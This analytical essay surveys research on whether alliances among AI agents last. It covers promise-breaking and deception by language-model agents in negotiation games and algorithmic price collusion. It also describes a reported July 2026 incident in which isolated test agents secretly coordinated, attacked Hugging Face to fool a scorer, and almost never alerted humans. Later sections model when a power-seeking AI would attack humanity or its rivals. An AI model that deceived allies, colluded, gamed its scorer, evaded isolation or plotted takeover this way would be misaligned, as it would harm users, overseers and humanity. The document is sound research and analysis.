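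In another game, diners who split the bill equally choose between a cheap dish and an expensive one. The expensive dish always gives the diner who orders it a higher payoff, so an agent that ignores its announcement and orders that dish will contradict the announcement half the time. GPT-5 contradicted its announcements 50% of the time.

Across all six games with three players, an agent that believed the others' announcements and chose the action with the highest payout, regardless of what it had announced itself, would break its own announcement in about 65% of cases. The nine models did so in 57% of cases on average. Their prompts told them to maximise their final payout, so many of these broken promises came from agents following the researchers' instructions.

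Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same temptations. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break its own. This is doubtful when the model would never have chosen the announcement, because a person who reads out somebody else's statement has hardly promised anything.

The breakdown of who gained and lost is more informative. Agents departed from their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain by doing so without making the group worse off, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain at the group's expense. This difference might reflect some concern for the group, though the two kinds of opportunity mostly arose in different games.

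A language model rated the agents' written reasoning in 20,428 cases of promise-breaking, and in most of them it found little or no sign that the agents knew they were breaking a promise. In *When Agents Lie*, by contrast, most deception was planned, perhaps because the agents had to write down a private plan first. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reached its decision.

### How prompts change loyalty

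O'Neill and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt by changing one player's instructions and keeping its three opponents the same. They ran 162 games for each version.

| Change to one agent | Games won | Follow-through rate | Negotiations involving deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| No negotiation allowed | 12.3% | None possible | None possible |
| Keep returning to one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% |
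| Propose deals that favour itself | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Ask others for more troops | 30.9% | 69.6% | 22.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |

Adding one sentence about deception roughly quadrupled the share of negotiations in which the agent deceived its partner. Its follow-through rate fell by only about 8 percentage points, so much of the extra deception probably involved misleading allies about its plans rather than breaking agreements. The instruction to keep one partner made the agent more reliable and far less deceptive. An operator may therefore be able to get a loyal agent about as easily as a treacherous one.

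The original prompt wasn't neutral either. The agents started conversations with a tool named "collude", and their instructions included reminders that deals were non-binding and could change. With different wording, the same models might have followed through on their deals at a different rate.

Deception seems to have helped the agent win, which is worrying if developers train agents to win games like this one. But the evidence is modest. The deceptive agent won 53 games instead of 36, and this was one of five changes to the agent that O'Neill and colleagues tested. None of the changes in win rate has a p-value below 0.01, the threshold set by a common correction for running five tests. The result also comes from one deceiver playing against three players with ordinary instructions. If all four were equally deceptive, each would win at most a quarter of the games on average, and they might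 stop believing one another.

Barring the agent from negotiating cut its wins by almost half. Its opponents could still make deals with each other, so this shows how much worse a player does when it alone has no allies, but not how the game would go if nobody could form an alliance.

### How often agents want to change groups

A follow-through rate measures whether agents keep individual promises, but an alliance can also break up because a member prefers another group. A division of agents into groups is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another group, or be alone, while everyone else stays put. Guo and colleagues studied this with six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. The agents formed teams to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. One agent could change teams in each round, and a run counted as unstable if agents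 still wanted to move after 30 rounds.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers asked the agents about their preferences. They ran 400 episodes with each of these prompts:

- Asking directly which team an agent preferred produced a stable result in 41.8% of runs.
- Asking it to reason step by step first raised this to 58.4%.
- Asking it to compare the teams' abilities, gaps, likely performance and coordination costs, then choose, raised it to 73.2%.

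Guo and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to consistency, or how often an agent gives the same answer when it faces the same choice again. Consistency was 0.64 with the direct question and 0.86 with the most detailed prompt. Randomness had about as large an effect as the prompt. With the same models and prompt, raising the temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random) from 0 to 1 reduced the share of stable results from 73.2% to 41.5%. An agent that changes teams because of random variation in its output is unreliable, but it is not defecting for gain.

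They also derived a minimum for the chance of a stable result. Suppose an agent repeats its choice with probability 0.86 when two teams are close in value and 0.98 when one is clearly better. Suppose also that agents who choose consistently reach a stable division 90% of the time. With five close decisions and ten easy ones, the minimum is 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90, or about 35%. With ten close decisions and ten easy ones, it is about 16%, because each additional close decision gives an agent another chance to change its choice. The calculation assumes that one decision doesn't affect another. The minimum is also only a loose guide, since the observed rate was more than twice as high.

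However, every agent would have done best alone under the researchers' payoff formula. The formula averages the team's best score in each of the three subjects, subtracts a coordination penalty that rises with team size, and divides the rest equally among the members. The first GPT-4 agent would get about 0.57 alone, but at most 0.19 in any team. Yet the teams had about two members on average. The researchers checked stability by asking agents whether they wanted to move, so the 73.2% measures how often agents were content to stay, whether or not they could have gained by leaving.

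The experiment also resembles choosing colleagues more than forming an alliance against an enemy, because the agents had no conflicting goals and could not attack former teammates. The models date from 2024, and Guo and colleagues expect newer ones to be more consistent and therefore more stable.

### Adding more agents

Guo and colleagues also repeated the experiment with different numbers of agents. Stable results became less common as the number rose, but most of the decline would occur even if each agent independently had a 95% chance of being content with its team, however many agents there were.

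| Agents | Stable results observed | Stable results if each agent is content 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82.3% | 81% |
| 6 | 73.2% | 74% |
| 8 | 64.8% | 66% |
| 10 | 57.2% | 60% |

Individual agents were therefore about as easy to satisfy in groups of ten as in groups of four. The whole arrangement was less stable with ten because one discontented agent was enough to upset it. The time limit may also have contributed, since runs with ten agents averaged 28.3 rounds and the limit was 30.

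Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in individual behaviour. Agents departed from their announcements in 56.7% of cases with three players, 56.0% with four and 57.1% with five. In three of the games, they tested up to ten players and found no clear trend.

Neither experiment tests how the number of agents affects the politics of an alliance. Shi and colleagues tested one agent at a time, with no real partners to betray, and Guo and colleagues' agents could not combine against anyone. The two conquest games let players combine against a rival, but the number of players was fixed at four in one and seven in the other. O'Neill and colleagues leave other group sizes to future work.

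### Weak opponents, strong opponents and copies

An agent's loyalty may also depend on whom it is playing with. One example comes from *So Long Sucker*, an informal forum post about 162 games between AI models in January 2026. The post is named after a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. A player must eventually betray its allies to win, so betrayal alone reveals nothing about a model's disposition, though the way a model carries it out might.

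In long games against weaker models, Gemini 3 Flash won 90% of the time. It often persuaded other players to put their chips in what it called an "alliance bank", promised to return them later, and then closed the bank. In short games it won only 9% of the time, while GPT-OSS 120B won 67%. An agent's skill at exploiting allies may therefore not show up in a brief test.

Gemini behaved differently in 16 games among four copies of itself. The alliance bank disappeared, and the copies repeatedly discussed a "rotation protocol" for taking turns. According to the post, Gemini exploits weaker models but cooperates with players it expects to reciprocate.

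Other explanations are possible. Four copies of a model are likely to think of the same scheme and find the same arguments for it convincing, as superrationality suggests. A trick is also less likely to work on a player that could have thought of it. Each copy won about a quarter of the games, but identical players would do that whether they took turns or constantly cheated each other. Games between Gemini and an equally strong model from another developer would help separate the effects of similarity from those of strength.

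Readers of the post also questioned how good the weaker players were. One tried the game and found that Kimi K2 kept making false claims about who held which chips and who was still playing. The author agreed that Kimi K2 struggled to keep track of the game. A player that loses track is easy to exploit, and its broken promises may be mistakes. Another reader pointed out that a game can require betrayal without requiring lies, because players could openly agree on the terms under which one will turn on the other.

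Groups of agents are not necessarily stable just because the agents are copies of one model. When Guo and colleagues used only one model at a time, 81.2% of runs with Claude produced stable results, compared with 78.5% with GPT-4 and 62.3% with Llama. Mixed groups fell in between, at 73.2%. Llama was also the least consistent of the three models, so six copies of an erratic model may be less stable than a mixture of steadier ones.

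The Diplomacy games give some evidence that strength matters. Kimi K2 played aggressively against weaker opponents and became more restrained against stronger ones. For every model except Claude Opus 4, relations with the other powers got worse as the player gained territory. This could be balancing against the strongest, but it could also be because much of a player's growth in Diplomacy comes at its neighbours' expense, which would damage relations even if nobody cared about the overall balance of power.

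Good relations may have held back OpenAI's o3, which stayed on unusually friendly terms with the other powers as it grew. When players could exchange messages, o3 scored only slightly higher than Kimi K2. Without messages, its lead was 3.1 points and statistically significant. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, some agents give up gains to keep an alliance, which we would not expect from the usual argument for rapid betrayal. But the researchers did not report a test of whether o3's lead was larger without messages than with them, so chance could explain the difference.

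### What might belong to the model itself

Comparing models under the same rules and prompt gives the best available evidence of their dispositions. In Diplomacy, Kimi K2 broke non-aggression promises more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Duffy and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how often it broke its promises, and suspect that training or design matters more. In the conquest game, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more of its agreements than the mixed group of agents and won twice as many games, so an agent doesn't have to be unreliable to succeed.

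Differences in ability can look like differences in character. The most honest model in Shi and colleagues' experiment was Qwen3-30B, which kept to its announcement in about 70% of cases. In the game where each player's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, it kept its word in about 80% of the cases where breaking it would have benefited the model without harming the group. It was also the least consistent of the nine models when asked the same question five times. It may have kept its word mostly because it failed to work out when it would benefit from breaking it. A more capable version trained in the same way could be much less honest.

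A fixed disposition should also appear in more than one game. Gemini 3 Flash, which took part in two of the experiments, departed from assigned announcements more often than any other model, at 68%, and cheated weaker players out of their chips, but it took turns with copies of itself. Someone who had seen only the games among copies would have judged it a fair partner. An AI system's record with one set of allies may therefore be a poor guide to how it will treat weaker allies, or the same allies once they have fallen behind.

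## Cooperation observed among AI systems in markets and live incidents

Programs that set prices for rival sellers have learned to keep prices high without being told to cooperate. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that were supposed to work alone organised themselves into a group and attacked a company. Both cases count against the view that AI alliances break down quickly, though neither involved allies that could destroy each other.

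### How pricing algorithms learn to collude

Sellers can keep prices high without talking if each answers an undercut with a price cut of its own. Economists call this tacit collusion.

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that simple learning programs can arrive at this arrangement by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price, given the prices sellers charged recently. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and corrects its estimates as profits come in. Two such programs, each rewarded only for its own profit, ended up charging more than the competitive price, at which neither could gain by changing its own price alone. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price, and the other retaliated, as *Learning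 to Charge More* (2025) recounts. The programs then went back to the high price.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses the same market with four sellers instead of two. Each seller earns 0.20 per period at the price that maximizes their joint profit, and 0.08 at the competitive price. Under the same demand formula, a seller that undercuts the other three can earn at most about 0.35 in one period. It gains 0.15 once, then loses 0.12 in every later period if the others respond by charging the competitive price from then on. Keeping the high price therefore pays if the chance of another period is at least 56%. The figure would be 39% with two sellers and 62% with five.

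Q-learning programs are slow to learn collusion. Calvano's programs needed about a million periods, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), or 114 years at one price change an hour. The paper also finds that newer algorithms learn collusive pricing much faster in some runs. A program can't learn to collude while its rival is choosing prices at random, because a random price is neither a reward nor a punishment. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, reports that Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude, and that collusion can break down when sellers move trained programs into a different market. It also finds little evidence that real sellers use Q-learning much.

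High prices can also arise when no seller punishes price cuts. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard learning algorithms against each other in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most pairs ended up charging close to cost. One algorithm, UCB, kept prices near the maximum when it faced a copy of itself, although it learns only from its own profits and does not use the rival's price. High prices alone are therefore weak evidence of an alliance, and retaliation against a price cut is much better evidence.

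### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in how they set prices. Stations that chose the software might have differed from the rest in other ways, so the economists used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

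In the working-paper version, Assad and her colleagues found that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, average margins did not change if one adopted the software, and rose by 28% if both did. Better demand prediction should also have raised margins at stations with no competitors, so softer competition is the more likely explanation. But the researchers did not observe the software punishing a price cut, and there is no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any software firm or fuel brand.

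### Language models and the number of sellers

In work that first appeared in 2024, Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in Calvano's two-seller market for 300 periods. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit, gave them no way to communicate and said nothing about coordination. According to Lee's summary, prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and the agents mentioned a fear of price wars in their written plans. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices rose.

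In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers. Each seller was a DeepSeek-R1 agent instructed to value future profits.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Three agents took longer than two to settle on a price, and five never sustained collusion during the experiment. An extra seller lowers the competitive price, which leaves more room for collusion to raise prices and helps explain why the increase was larger with three sellers than with two. In the market Lee used, perfect collusion would raise prices by 31% with two sellers and 46% with three. If the market in Keppo and colleagues' experiment was similar, two and three agents achieved roughly the same share of the possible increase.

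Cooperation may have collapsed with five sellers because a larger group with no way to talk finds it harder to settle on one price, or to tell a rival's experiment from an attack. The temptation to defect probably had little to do with it, since sellers that value future profits should easily meet a threshold of 62%.

Having four sellers does not always prevent collusion either. Lee ran markets for 200 periods, each with four agents using the same model. The models were the cheapest from each of four developers, with reasoning set to the minimum. Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. In these experiments, the choice of model mattered at least as much as the number of sellers.

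### Sellers that differ

Allied AI powers would probably run on different systems, so it matters whether collusion survives when the sellers are not copies. Keppo and colleagues changed one of the two agents at a time:

| Change to one of the two sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| A smaller model | 21% |
| Cares mainly about immediate profit | 10% |
| Sees less market data | 7% |
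| Uses Q-learning and keeps learning | 8% |
| Uses Q-learning but has stopped learning | 2% |

Differences in patience, information and method all weakened collusion, but a difference in model size hardly did. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed it. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), an older review, describes a more advanced algorithm that exploited a slower one instead of colluding with it.

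Lee's mixed markets, taken together, were not significantly less collusive than markets of identical agents. The only one that was significantly less collusive had one agent from each developer. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the models they combined, because Gemini opened with the highest price and gave the other agents a high price to follow. Two GPT agents out of four were enough to stop any market from settling.

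Gemini earned less from this than its followers did, because Claude and DeepSeek agents priced a few cents below it and took more of the sales. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. The arrangement lasted despite these small defections, whereas a theory in which cooperation depends on punishment would predict that such tolerance invites more cheating until the arrangement collapses. An AI alliance might hold together similarly if its most committed member would rather tolerate some cheating than retaliate.

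Cooperation also depends on what the agents can see. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents that set a price every period and saw the full history of their rival's prices kept prices high, even though the cheaper seller got every customer. Agents that updated their pricing only occasionally, from summaries of their own profits, moved toward the competitive price. Successful human cartels also monitored their members closely. Restricting what AI systems know about each other might therefore break up their cooperation more effectively than changing their instructions.

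These sellers have opposed interests, since each gains by taking the others' customers, so the experiments are better evidence about rivals than any involving agents with a shared task. But pricing experiments leave out the possibility that undercutting drives rivals out of business, so a seller that loses customers in one period can retaliate in the next. If a seller in Lee's market could eliminate the other three by undercutting them, it would then earn about 0.55 per period alone, compared with 0.20 from colluding. With more than about a 25% chance of eliminating them, undercutting would be more profitable than colluding, however much the sellers valued future profits.

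### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research and published the main independent account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

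About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had its own task and its own score. Many of the tasks were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and the agents assigned those tasks were all trying to get the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about the scorer. A trick that worked for one agent would probably work for the others, and one agent's pass took nothing away from another's, so they had almost nothing to compete over.

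Under those conditions, the agents cooperated readily. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. METR noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks so that the others could learn from the results.

The volunteers often gave up little by being generous, because many thought they had already spoiled their own chances. One with plenty of its budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another promised to take a risk for the group, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently went ahead after a third agent pressed it to keep its word. The agent that had first proposed one kind of risky experiment withdrew from its own attempt minutes before finishing, because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the benefit.

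The software engineer Sean Goedecke reads the episode as ordinary bargaining. He quotes an agent that saw no benefit to its own task in helping a peer, but reasoned that the group might find something useful if somebody had more time. In his view, current models do not treat other copies' tasks as their own. That fits some of the evidence, but METR also describes agents that arranged to pass on information after their own runs had ended, when other agents could no longer help them in return. Training may explain this better than bargaining or kindness. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain settings, and they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

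Few agents refused. One decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the group for permission to email someone outside, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be manipulative. Others had ethical doubts but carried on. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some saw no obvious way to reach a human, but they did not look for one. This is discouraging for Drexler's proposal, although he had in mind a variety of systems, and these agents were nearly all copies of one another.

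Most of the conflicts METR describes look like accidents. Agents overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to wait, and left too little time for anyone to object. Although the agents were copies of one model with a common aim, some began signing their messages cryptographically after one mistakenly posted under another's name, partly to guard against deliberate impersonation.

METR warns that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The investigators had six days and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on Sol to read most of them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR studied only those that used the message board. The 90% figure therefore covers only agents that had already chosen to use the board, and is little evidence of how many agents would have joined if invited.

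The group never faced the hardest test of an alliance, which is how its members behave after they win. Early on July 12, before the agents had found a general way to fool the scorer, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside shut them down. Even if they had succeeded, they would have had little to divide. If only ten agents could have passed, each shared discovery would have helped the sharer's competitors, and the agents would have had a reason to keep secrets or sabotage each other.

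## Whether a world of many AI powers would last, and whether it would be safer

Neither the pricing programs nor the agents that attacked Hugging Face could destroy one another. Among AI systems that could, shifting alliances might never form, because the first system strong enough could disable the rest, though its success would depend largely on timing.

### How long a leader has to strike

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two power-seeking AI systems, one of which starts developing before the other. The leader plans an attack as soon as it can, and the laggard starts building a defence as soon as it can. The leader wins if its attack takes less time than the laggard's delay plus the time needed to build the defence.

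Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20. If the laggard is 60 days behind the leader, its defence is ready on day 80, 50 days too late, and only the leader survives. If it is 5 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25 and both systems survive. The outcome changes at a lag of 10 days. If defending takes longer than attacking, the leader wins however small the lag is.

Nobody knows these times for real systems, but rough guesses can still give a probability. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an observer who expects the lag to be months and the attack and defence times to be days is at least 92% confident that one system will prevail. In another, attack takes 30 days on average, defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, which makes the chance of a single winner 0.3%. An average lag of 27 days would raise that chance to 50%, and a 12-day difference is far too small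 for anyone to forecast.

Defence may well be slower than attack in cyberwarfare, at least when both sides invest little. If a system has 100 security flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. The defender is safe once it has found nearly all the flaws, so heavy investment could favour defence.

Scarce computing power can also help the side that is behind. If an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50, and the defending side is 51 days behind, the attack comes one day before the defence is ready. If a shortage makes both take 50% longer, the attack comes on day 150, but the defence is ready on day 126.

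The simplest version of the model makes eight assumptions:

- There are only two systems.
- The leader can attack but not defend, and the laggard can defend but not attack.
- Both act as soon as they can.
- Both know which of them is ahead.
- An attack always works against an unfinished defence and never works against a finished one.
- They interact only once.
- Each chooses without knowing what the other has chosen.
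- They cannot avoid conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four assumptions. For example, a leader that weighs its prospects may decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 20. It will attack only if its chance of success is above 50%. If failure does it little harm, so that a failed attack is worth 50, it will attack if its chance is above 20%.

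The model's ban on bargaining matters most here because it rules out agreements that might keep both systems alive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the ban with Fearon's two causes of war, private information and commitment problems. A laggard gains nothing by making concessions for peace if the leader can accept them and attack anyway. But the model's pessimistic conclusion then depends on AI systems being unable to bind themselves. The two philosophers accept that more than one power would be more likely to survive if the leader had a reason to keep an agreement, such as valuable trade.

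If AI systems can't bargain with each other, uncertainty about who is stronger can prevent war. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't rule out being attacked while it prepares its own attack, so it has more reason to defend. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest limiting what AI systems know about each other's capabilities. If the systems can bargain, the same secrecy could cause a war by making each side misjudge what the other would accept.

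### More than two systems

A leader that wants sole control has to defeat all its rivals. The 30-day attack in the first example would beat any one rival that is 60 days behind, because that rival's defences won't be ready until day 80. But if preparing three attacks takes three times as long as preparing one, the leader needs 90 days to attack three such rivals, and their defences will be ready first. Each extra system is also another possible attacker, which gives everyone more reason to defend.

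This protection depends on the rivals having different weaknesses. If a leader has an independent 92% chance of defeating each rival, its chance of defeating ten of them is about 43%. If they all run the same vulnerable software, one successful attack could disable all ten, and the chance remains 92%.

Even in this extension, each system defends itself alone. If laggards shared a finished defence, only one of them would need to complete it in time. On the other hand, a leader that destroyed eight of ten rivals would have failed by the model's standard, although only three powers, including the leader, would be left to form alliances.

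### When waiting pays

An AI system that has to defeat humans as well as its rivals faces a different timing problem. It becomes stronger while it waits, but developers keep building new rivals. In a simple model, its chance of gaining control is its chance of defeating humans divided by the number of contenders that would then compete for it. That number includes the system, and a weak rival can count as less than one.

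Suppose the chance of defeating humans starts at 1% and doubles every year until it reaches 100%, while the number of contenders starts at one and grows by half every year. The last column swaps the two growth rates.

| Years waited | Chance of defeating humans | Contenders | Chance of control | Chance of control with rates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
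| 4 | 16% | 5.1 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 64% | 11.4 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.6 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

With the original rates, the system's best strategy is to wait about six and a half years, until its victory over humans is certain, and then attack immediately. With the rates swapped, its best strategy is to attack at once, even though it will probably fail. Attacking at once would still be best if it started from 0.01% instead of 1%. Systems that improve slowly therefore have the most reason to attack early, and their failed attacks could warn humans about the others.

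A system might also wait and try to slow its rivals' arrival. With the swapped rates, suppose it stages a limited attack in the third year that makes people wary of new AI. This halves its own chance of defeating humans but cuts the yearly growth in contenders from 100% to 20%. Its best chance of control rises to about 2%, twice what it would get by attacking at the start. If the slowdown takes six years to arrange, its best chance afterwards is about 0.4%, so attacking at the start would give it better odds.

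Several systems could instead share what they know, so that their chance of victory grows faster than the number of contenders. They would wait, hide their plans and attack together, possibly after destroying any system that refused to join. This would be very dangerous for humans because they would see no failed attacks beforehand. But the members would have to trust each other for years, even though the slowest-growing one has a reason to attack its partners or report them to humans.

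The opposite can happen if defeating humans would also give the victor power over the other AI systems. As soon as one system approaches victory, all the others urgently need to stop it, and they may help humans do so. The next system to get close meets the same resistance. Humans could survive for a long time this way, though their AI partners would still oppose anything that threatened all AI systems, such as shutting down the electricity supply.

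The model assumes that after defeating humanity, the AI systems would fight each other until one remained. If they instead divided the prize equally, each would get the same amount on average as from an equal chance of winning everything, and the best time to attack would not change. The model is therefore better evidence about when AI systems might strike than about whether their alliances would survive a victory.

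### Conquest by a fast-growing leader

Even if several AI powers exist at first, one might outgrow the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which one project's constant six-month lead over another produces an enormous gap in ability. Each project needs nine months to get from human-level ability to a crossover point, after which the system drives most of its own improvement and needs only three more months to become a strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover point.

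Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the gap makes no difference in their model, where a finished defence stops any attacker. This assumption seems too generous to the defender. They allow that a much more capable attacker might be more likely to get through, and if so, the speed of the final stretch matters a great deal.

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares one system's lead over its rival with the time a system takes to double its ability by improving itself. With a two-month lead and a six-month doubling time, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable as its rival. With a one-week doubling time, it is nearly 400 times as capable. In January 2026 the essay estimated that training a successor took three to six months, which would allow few rounds of improvement in a close race. That limit would matter less if systems learned to improve without retraining.

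A leader would also have to use its ability to take control before others caught up. Winning elections or buying up the world's computers would probably take too long in a race that lasts only months. Hacking a rival to sabotage its training runs could be much faster, so the essay treats the security of AI companies as one of the main factors that determine whether the world ends up with one power or many.

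One AI system could also conquer the others slowly. If two systems grow at the same percentage rate, a leader that starts 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If greater size also lets it grow faster, its lead widens. Human empires eventually became too large to coordinate, but copies of an AI system with a shared goal might avoid much of that problem. The leader's conquests would then add to its advantage, as Qin's did.

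### Many powers that unite by treaty

Rivals could also create a single top authority, Bostrom's singleton, by agreement. They would need an enforcer strong enough to overcome any of them.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, describes such a treaty in one of its endings. In July 2028 an American system, Safer-4, and a Chinese one, DeepCent-2, negotiate a division of outer space. Because neither trusts the other, they design a third system, Consensus-1, to enforce the treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it, along with chips that can run only Consensus-1.

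Both countries then replace their old chips at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. They don't need to find every chip, because once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war against its own machines.

The two AI systems keep to their agreement throughout, but it is a disaster for China's government. DeepCent-2 tells China's leaders only about a decoy peace treaty, and around 2030 the AI systems help to overthrow them. Countries then join a world government under obvious American control, which ends the division of power the agreement was meant to settle.

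The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a similar story with three AI systems. Two, Agent-4 and Deep-2, have goals at odds with humanity's. The third, Elara-3, is aligned, meaning it pursues what its human principals want. Agent-4 and Deep-2 become allies. Each would betray the other if it could seize power alone, but neither ever can, so the alliance lasts.

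Agent-4 and Deep-2 estimate they have a 10% chance of taking over the world by force, and they use that threat to bargain with Elara-3. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% for the United States and its allies. Consensus-1 again enforces the deal, but making enough of the new chips takes nearly a year. Until then, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and search for hidden data centres, because any party that cheated could gain a decisive advantage.

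Both stories are fiction, and the same idea produces both endings. The second scenario's author first tried to write an ending without Consensus-1 but ran into problems. He didn't know whether this reflected a fact about the world or a lack of imagination. He also thought the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and chose the version in which it holds partly because that version was easier to work out.

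### What could keep several powers alive

A treaty doesn't have to create a single enforcer, and systems that can already defend themselves have less need of one. If attackers rarely succeed, a power can survive without having allies or trusting anyone, and a leader gains little from being somewhat stronger. Governments might also sabotage any project that looked close to dominating the others before it could attack.

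Some pessimistic accounts of AI rivalry assume both that no system can easily take over and that whoever attacks first wins. These assumptions are in tension. If a first strike reliably wins, the first capable system can take over before a world of many powers is established. If several powers have coexisted for years, a first strike probably isn't reliable. New weapons could change that, so a long peace would not guarantee peace in the next decade.

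Distance should help defenders even more than good security does. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, warfare between distant parts of space would mostly favour whoever was there first, so systems that settled far apart might be able to hold their territory indefinitely. This also makes the period before settlement more dangerous. A system that could stop its rivals from launching spacecraft would eventually own most of the universe, even if it left those rivals alone on Earth. It might have to keep up the blockade for thousands or millions of years, which would give the others a long time to unite against it.

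Alliances against the leader could preserve several powers even where attack is easy and growth is fast. The essay compares this to multiplayer strategy games. A player who gets ahead of computer-controlled opponents usually keeps growing until they win, but human opponents notice the lead and join forces.

These games exaggerate how well balancing works, as the essay acknowledges. The players can talk instantly, and most care only about winning, while historical rulers often wanted other things and struggled to communicate. In both respects, AI systems might be more like the players than the rulers. The games also tend to end with two large blocs of nearly equal strength. If the members of each bloc merged, a world of many powers would become a world of two without any conquest.

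The essay predicts a lasting group of several AI powers unless one system gains a decisive early lead. Its argument is reasonable for systems that start with similar abilities and grow at similar rates, but much weaker if a single breakthrough can multiply one system's ability before the others have time to organise.

### One draw or many

Suppose each new AI system has a 10% chance of being aligned with human interests. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a world with many surviving systems is probably safer, because humans would have some powerful advocates.

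How much safer depends on what a minority of allies can do.

| Independent systems | Chance that at least one is aligned | Chance that most are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 11 | 69% | 0.03% |
| 21 | 89% | Less than 0.001% |

Adding AI systems helps a lot if one aligned system is enough to protect humanity, but makes a good outcome almost impossible if humans need a majority on their side. One ally would help much more if defence were strong or the hostile systems were rivals, but it would achieve little if those systems could unite easily.

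If each system's chance of being aligned rises to 60%, most of a group of eleven will be aligned about 75% of the time. Many powers are then safer than one, even if the majority always gets its way.

All these figures assume that the systems succeed or fail independently. Developers use similar training methods, so one mistake might affect every system. In the extreme case, either all the systems are aligned or none are, and having more of them doesn't improve the 10% chance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that greater variety among AI systems makes it harder for one of them to defeat the rest, but may also stop developers from using one reliable method to align them all.

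### War among many powers

Humans could die in a war between AI systems even if none of the systems wanted to harm them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider this the main risk of having many powers. They say that with enough conflict, a single attempt to create an aligned ruler could be safer.

The comparison depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. Suppose aligned systems can protect humanity from everything except a ruinous war, and the chance of such a war is 2% a year. For about 114 years, humanity's chance of having survived stays above the 10% it would have under a single ruler. At 0.5% a year, it stays above 10% for about 460 years. If the powers can reduce the yearly risk quickly enough, for example by spreading out across space, the chance of survival may never fall below 10%.

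More powers also mean more places where a war can start. If each of 100 powers has a 0.1% chance of starting a ruinous war each year, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 9.5%. Good defences would lower this risk by making attacks less destructive. If attack has the advantage over defence, a single hostile system can do immense damage, and many friendly ones may be unable to prevent it.

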